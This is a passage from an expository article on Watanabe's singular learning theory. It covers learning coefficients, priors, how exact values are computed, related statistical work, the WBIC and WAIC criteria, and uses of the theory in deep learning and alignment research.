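λ ≤ ½ {K₀(M+N+1) + (K−K₀) min(M+1, N)}.

With M = 10, N = 1, K = 10 and K₀ = 2, this bound is 16, while d/2 = 60. A network with only the two necessary units has 24 parameters and a classical coefficient of 12. The eight redundant units therefore raise the leading term of the Bayesian error by at most a third. The bound can be far from the true value. For the hundred-unit network above, the same argument gives 50, while the true value is 5.

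### Jeffreys' prior

These bounds assume a prior that is positive everywhere inside the parameter space. Statisticians like Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to √(det I(w)), because it does not depend on how one parametrizes the model. But in a neural network it is zero wherever a smaller network could compute the same function, because det I(w) is zero there.

For the one-unit network a·tanh(bx), expanding the Fisher matrix shows that Jeffreys' prior, √(det I), is proportional to |a||b|³ near the crossing. H is proportional to a²b², so the candidates for λ are (1+1)/2 = 1 and (3+1)/2 = 2. The smaller one gives λ = 1 = d/2 with m = 1, whereas a uniform prior gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Watanabe proves that with Jeffreys' prior λ is at least d/2 in any model that contains the true distribution, and that for three-layer perceptrons λ = d/2 and m = 1. F(n) then has the same form as BIC.

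Jeffreys' prior helps with choosing a model but is the worse choice for prediction. In the example with ten inputs and one output, each redundant hidden unit adds 6 log n to F(n) under Jeffreys' prior and, by the bound, about ½ log n under a positive prior. At n = 1,000 these are 41 and 3.5, so Jeffreys' prior penalizes an oversized network much more heavily. However, the leading term of the ten-unit network's prediction error is 60/n under Jeffreys' prior and at most 16/n under a positive one.

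Watanabe concludes cautiously in the paper that Jeffreys' prior "may enable us to find the true model with higher probability". The annual report in KAKEN describes it as the only prior that makes model selection equivalent to the regular case. That claim is too strong, because for the one-unit network a prior proportional to |a|b² also gives λ = 1 and m = 1.

### When the truth lies outside the model

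A real data source is rarely a finite neural network. For this case the NIPS 2000 paper has a bound instead of an exact formula. Let D(k) be the smallest Kullback distance from the true distribution to a network with k hidden units, and let λ(k) be the bound above with K₀ = k. Then, for a positive prior,

F(n) ≤ min over k from 0 to K of [ n·D(k) + λ(k) log n ] + O(1).

Using more units reduces D(k) but increases λ(k). With M = 10, N = 1 and K = 10, λ(k) = 5 + 5.5k, so another unit tightens the bound only if it reduces D(k) by more than 5.5(log n)/n. That threshold is about 0.038 at n = 1,000 and 0.0006 at n = 100,000, so the best k is small when n is small and grows with n. A network with k active units is a singular point of the larger model, which is why the KAKEN report describes this process as selecting suitable singularities.

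Watanabe derives a similar bound for the generalization error, D(k) + λ(k)/n minimized over k, assuming that G(n) has an asymptotic expansion. This step is less secure, because an upper bound on F(n) does not limit its individual increments. An asymptotic expansion constrains G(n) only for very large n, when the smallest D(k) determines the minimum anyway. So the theorem supports the picture of a gradually growing network for the cumulative error, but this picture remains a heuristic for the error at a particular n.

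### How far exact values reach

Watanabe announced "an algorithm to calculate" λ and m in the abstract of his ALT'99 paper, and wrote in his NIPS 1999 abstract that they can be "algorithmically calculated". A year later, he wrote that finding a complete resolution is "not so easy" in general. These statements are compatible because H is equivalent to a polynomial near each true parameter, and Hironaka's theorem guarantees that any polynomial can be resolved in finitely many steps, but someone still has to find the polynomial and choose where to blow up, and the number of charts grows quickly. The grant report for 2000 lists calculating the prediction accuracy of concrete models as a task for the following year.

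One simple rule from earlier work chooses each blow-up by picking the variables with the lowest exponents, but on some polynomials it never stops. Hirose proved that a rule based on the difference in exponents between terms always stops for sums of two monomials and gives their exact λ. For longer sums, Hirose's method gives only an upper bound on λ.

Existing results in algebraic geometry were of limited help because they mostly concern the complex numbers. Over the complex numbers, a² + b² factors into (a+ib)(a−ib) and is zero along two crossing lines, while over the real numbers it is zero only at the origin. Lin (2010) therefore developed symbolic algebra methods for the real case, mainly for discrete models, in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*.

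Most exact values come from studies of a single family of models. Researchers have found them for naive Bayesian networks, restricted Boltzmann machines and several kinds of mixture models. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross, Kosta and colleagues, 2025) covers factor analysis, which explains correlations between many variables by a few hidden ones. For tanh networks with several inputs, Aoyagi found exact values for up to four hidden units when the true function is zero.

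Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates a formula for the learning coefficient λ of linear networks with any number of layers. For layers of width ten and a true function of zero, it gives λ = 50 with one weight matrix, 37.5 with two and 27.5 with ten. Each further matrix adds 100 parameters but leaves λ at 27.5. Adding biases to every layer raises λ by only half the number of outputs. Aoyagi also treats three-layer networks with ReLU units, which the 1999 theorem does not cover, by dividing the input space into regions where the network is linear.

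For other activation functions, mainly bounds are known. Kurumadani's formula gives a bound for most analytic activation functions, including swish, and it matches the known exact values when the network has one input. For the linear network with two matrices of width ten, the formula gives 50, while the exact value is 37.5.

A general algorithm that returns exact values appeared only in August 2026, and it handles only two parameters. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, use the Newton polygon instead of blow-ups. It is drawn by plotting the exponents of each term of H as a point. For (a² − b³)² the points are (4,0), (2,3) and (0,6). The line through them meets the diagonal at (2.4, 2.4), so λ = 1/2.4 = 5/12, which matches the value from the blow-ups. Some functions need a change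 of variables first, and the older version of this method might never finish correcting that change. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues identified the cases in which this happens, treated them separately, and proved a limit on the number of steps. The algorithm cannot yet handle the two-unit tanh network of 1999, which has four parameters.

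## How the work was received, tested and extended

In the 2000 annual report on his government grant, Watanabe wrote that he had originated the research himself and had not imported it from abroad. The mathematical tools were older, but colleagues agreed that this use of them was new. In *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) credit Watanabe as the first to study the effect of singularities in Bayesian inference, and call the results "remarkable". Amari had by then written two papers with Watanabe.

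Many of the early publications were in Japanese, including five of the nine listed in the report for 2000. Among those five were a magazine article and a contribution to an encyclopedia of brain science. Watanabe also wrote a four-page forum piece for applied mathematicians, *Resolution of Singularities in Statistical Inference* (2000), and later an article for the Japanese AI society's journal, *Artificial Intelligence and Singular Learning Machines* (2004). The grant was small, at ¥3.9 million over three years.

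The main Japanese researchers on the problem knew each other's work well. Fukumizu (2000), in *ニューラルネットワークと非正則モデルの推定理論* ("Neural networks and the estimation theory of non-regular models"), reports on an unfunded project at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics. Its members were Fukumizu, Watanabe, Amari, Hagiwara and the statisticians Kuriki and Eguchi.

### Likelihood, geometry and Bayesian averages

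Hagiwara and Fukumizu studied maximum likelihood. According to Amari and colleagues, Hagiwara, Toda and Usui were the first to notice the problem in neural networks, when they found that AIC did not choose network sizes well. Hagiwara later showed, according to Yamazaki and Watanabe's *Stochastic Complexity of Bayesian Networks* (2003), that maximum likelihood in these models makes the training error very small and the generalization error very large. Fukumizu extended the random-field method of Hartigan and of Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat from mixtures to multilayer perceptrons. The same singularity can hurt maximum likelihood and help Bayesian learning because a model near it can depart from the true distribution in many directions. Maximum likelihood picks the direction that best fits the noise, whereas a Bayesian learner averages over all of them.

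Amari was more interested in how singularities affect training. In the one-unit network a·tanh(bx), near a = b = 0, the slope of the error is roughly proportional to b in the direction of a, and to a in the direction of b. Both slopes are tiny there, so gradient descent slows down even if the true parameter is a regular point far away. Amari and colleagues use this kind of argument to explain plateaus, the long stretches of training in which the error hardly falls. Amari's remedy, the natural gradient, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which lengthens the steps where the matrix is small. The matrix has no inverse on the singular set, so the method still needs a separate analysis there.

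The two programmes also treat the geometry in opposite ways. Watanabe blows up the crossing, while Amari and colleagues merge all parameters that give the same distribution into one point. For the one-unit network, this merging shrinks the whole cross to a point where two pieces of the new space meet. For a mixture of two normals with overall mean zero, let u be the distance between the components and v the mixing proportion. With v fixed, the mixture departs from a single normal by an amount proportional to u² in one direction and to u³ in another, so as u varies it traces a cusp whose tip is the single normal.

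This picture applies only when u is small and v stays away from 0 and 1. When v approaches 0 or 1 and u is not small, the merged space extends into infinitely many dimensions. Watanabe likewise notes in the 2024 review that merging equivalent parameters restores identifiability but generally makes the neighbourhood of a former singularity infinite-dimensional, so the parameters are no easier to interpret.

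Singularities of the merged space also differ from singularities among the true parameters. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, studies networks with polynomial activation functions, where the set of functions a network can compute can have singular points that do not come from any smaller network. Graziani proves that if all the real parameters behind such a function satisfy a regularity condition, λ does not drop there and equals d/2, with m = 1, where d is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the network's symmetry group.

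### A true distribution close to a singularity

The theorems of 1999–2001 apply when the true distribution lies exactly on the singular set, and the classical formula applies when it lies far enough from that set, given the sample size. Neither applies in the range between, where the data are barely enough to distinguish the true distribution from one on the singular set.

At NIPS 2002, Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, examined this range by moving the truth closer as n grows. Their learner is

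y = a·(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)) + noise,

with one hidden unit, N weights leading into it and fixed orthonormal functions eⱼ. The true function has the same form, with a = a₀/√n and b = b₀. Let s = |a₀|·‖b₀‖. The Kullback distance from the truth to the nearest singularity is then s²/(2n), so the total evidence against the zero function stays at about s²/2 however many observations there are.

The comparison model is ordinary linear regression with coefficients wⱼ = abⱼ. It can represent exactly the same functions, and its error is N/(2n) wherever the truth lies. When the truth is the zero function (s = 0), the singular model's error is 1/(2n) for every N. Watanabe and Amari calculated the error numerically for N from 2 to 6 and other values of s:

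| Input weights N | Where the singular model predicts worse than regression |
|---|---|
| 2 | s > 2.8 |
| 3 | 3.8 < s < 6.8 |
| 4, 5, 6 | nowhere |

For large s they also derived the expansion

2n·G(n) ≈ N − (N−1)(N−3)/s².

The correction makes the singular model worse for N = 2 and better for N ≥ 4. At s = 10, its score is 2.01 instead of 2 with two weights, and 9.37 instead of 10 with ten weights. The possible loss is therefore small compared with the gain near the singularity. The paper's statement that the singular model always does better for N ≥ 4 is based on this expansion and the three computed curves.

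For N = 3 the correction is zero, so the comparison at large s depends on the next term. That term, derived from their formula, is +12/s⁴, so the singular model should remain slightly worse for all large s. The upper limit of 6.8 is probably due to limited numerical precision, since the excess there is well under one percent.

Because the two models contain the same functions, only their priors differ. A smooth prior on a and b becomes, near zero, a prior on w proportional to 1/‖w‖^(N−1), which pulls estimates towards zero. Statisticians had known since Stein's work in 1956 that, in three or more dimensions, a suitable pull reduces the average squared error whatever the true value. The standard James–Stein estimator shrinks an estimate by a fraction proportional to N−2. Here the factor is N−1, which is a little too strong, so to this order there is no gain in three dimensions and a loss in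 two.

The first of Watanabe and Amari's two further conclusions is that the model with the smallest stochastic complexity is not always the best predictor. When the truth is at a distance c/n, minimizing stochastic complexity selects the zero function with probability approaching one, however large c is, because the larger model improves the fit by only a bounded amount while its complexity grows like ½ log n. But the zero function has an error of c/n, which exceeds the larger model's error if c is large.

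The second concerns training error. In a regular model, the expected training error (measured relative to the true distribution) is −d/(2n), the negative of the generalization error d/(2n), and AIC relies on this symmetry. Near a singularity the symmetry fails. For large s, the two coefficients sum to about 2(N−1)/s² instead of zero, so one can't estimate the generalization error by adding AIC's usual correction to the training error.

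In the 2003 report on the next grant, Watanabe stated the finding in general terms. He wrote that a singular model may predict worse than a regular one when both have few parameters, but predicts better when they have many, whether or not the truth lies on a singularity. The test supports this only for one hidden unit whose output is linear in the weights.

### Bayesian networks and algebraic statistics

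Watanabe's own group moved on to other models. Yamazaki and Watanabe studied Bayesian networks in which every hidden variable is connected directly to the observed ones. They showed that λ is at most half the number of parameters of the true network, plus 1 for every superfluous hidden state. The added term is 1 because a superfluous state with probability a adds at most a constant times a to the Kullback distance. Since a cannot be negative, the corresponding zeta function is the integral of a^z from zero, which has its pole at −1. The many other parameters attached to that state do not increase the bound.

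A model with ten observed binary variables and two hidden variables of three states each has 94 parameters, so its BIC penalty is 47 log n. If the true network has one hidden variable with two states, it has 21 parameters, and the model has three superfluous states. The bound on the coefficient of log n is then 10.5 + 3 = 13.5. Yamazaki and Watanabe concluded that BIC needs improvement for Bayesian networks. The 2003 grant report also mentions upper bounds for normal mixtures and for hidden Markov models, which describe sequences generated by an unobserved changing state.

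Outside this group, Rusakov and Geiger applied the 2001 theorem to naive Bayesian networks in a 2005 paper in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The theory also reached algebraic statistics, which treats statistical models as solution sets of polynomial equations. Watanabe cited *Lectures on Algebraic Statistics*, a 2009 book by Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant, in *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory* (2010). Lin, whose symbolic methods came out of the same field, introduced the theory in a 2012 talk, *Studying model asymptotics with singular learning theory*, with applications in machine learning and computational biology in mind.

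Lin's abstract presents the theory "as outlined in" Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Many later authors also cite the book for the theory, so citations of the 1999–2001 papers alone understate the influence of those papers.

Mathematicians have also studied λ for its own sake. Fadinger-Held and Windisch use it to measure how wrong common school mistakes are. A student who writes (x+y)² = x² + y² makes an error of 2xy, which is zero on the same cross as in Watanabe's simplest example. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the theory to psychometric models, which psychologists use to analyze test answers.

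### Criteria that do not require λ

The theorem is awkward to use in practice because λ depends on the unknown true distribution, and for most models nobody has calculated λ. Three later criteria deal with this problem in different ways.

Drton and Plummer's singular BIC, published in 2017, keeps the form of BIC but replaces d/2 with an estimate of λ. It is useful where λ, or a good bound on it, is available for each candidate true model.

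Watanabe's WBIC avoids the calculation. It averages the negative log-likelihood over a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to a small power β. This flattens the posterior and raises the average of nH(w) from about λ to about λ/β. With β = 1/log n, this average is about λ log n, the leading term of the stochastic complexity. An analyst can therefore estimate this term by sampling from one posterior, although sampling may be hard in a large model.

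WAIC, also by Watanabe, estimates prediction error. It takes the variance of log p(Xᵢ|w) over the ordinary posterior for each observation and adds the average of these variances to the training loss. This works because the expected generalization error is λ/n and the expected training error is (λ−2ν)/n, where ν is a second constant that Watanabe calls the singular fluctuation. The average variance estimates the gap between them, 2ν/n. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν = λ = d/2, so the correction is d/n, as in AIC. In a singular model ν and λ generally differ, which explains the broken symmetry in the test with Amari.

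WAIC grew out of what Watanabe called the equations of state, which he found during a larger grant that ran from 2006 to 2009 and paid ¥14 million in 2007 alone. KAKEN's report on the project, written with a year of the grant left, called them the first substantial advance in statistics since Fisher's theory of regular models. It also said that they were not yet well known worldwide, despite several invited talks, and attributed this to the researchers' weak publicity skills. Watanabe's curriculum vitae lists the Ichimura Prize for Science in 2006. In 2022 he wrote that the results were being used in many practical fields of data science and AI. His home page now refers visitors to search engines for "many researchers' new wonderful results".

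### Deep learning and AI alignment

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, by Wei, Murfet and colleagues, made the case in 2020 for applying the theory to modern neural networks. Much of the work since then builds on a successor to the bound of the NIPS 2000 paper, in which a Bayesian learner trades fit against the number of active hidden units. In the 2024 review, Watanabe divides the parameter space into regions. Let L(w_k) be the lowest expected loss in region k, and λ_k the learning coefficient there. Up to terms of order log log n, the stochastic complexity (now with the entropy left in) is

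the minimum over k of [ n·L(w_k) + λ_k log n ],

and the posterior concentrates on the region that attains this minimum. Suppose one region has λ = 5, and another has λ = 20 but a loss lower by 0.01. The posterior prefers the first until n is about 14,000 and then moves to the second. Watanabe calls such a jump a phase transition and warns that it makes it difficult to tell whether learning is going wrong. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after it has fitted its training data.

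AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their designers intend, mainly want to know which of several possible solutions a network has learned. An Alignment Forum page on the theory says it has "great promise for the mathematical foundations of modern machine learning". These researchers use Watanabe's λ to measure a solution's complexity. *Patterning* (2026) explains that, among solutions with equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the smallest λ. One objection is that engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which follows a single path to a single parameter, rather than by sampling from a posterior. The usual reply, given in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), is to treat the neighbourhood of each parameter along the training path as a small Bayesian model. Researchers can then estimate a local learning coefficient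 by sampling nearby parameters, and the paper cites several experiments in which such estimates recovered information about the local geometry. This justifies using λ to measure a trained network, but it gives weaker support to the claim that training tends to find solutions with small λ, because the theorem behind that claim is about the posterior. Watanabe's review likens gradient descent with random noise to the Langevin equation of physics, whose long-run distribution can be the posterior, but the noise in training comes from random batches of data and may not have the form this result requires.
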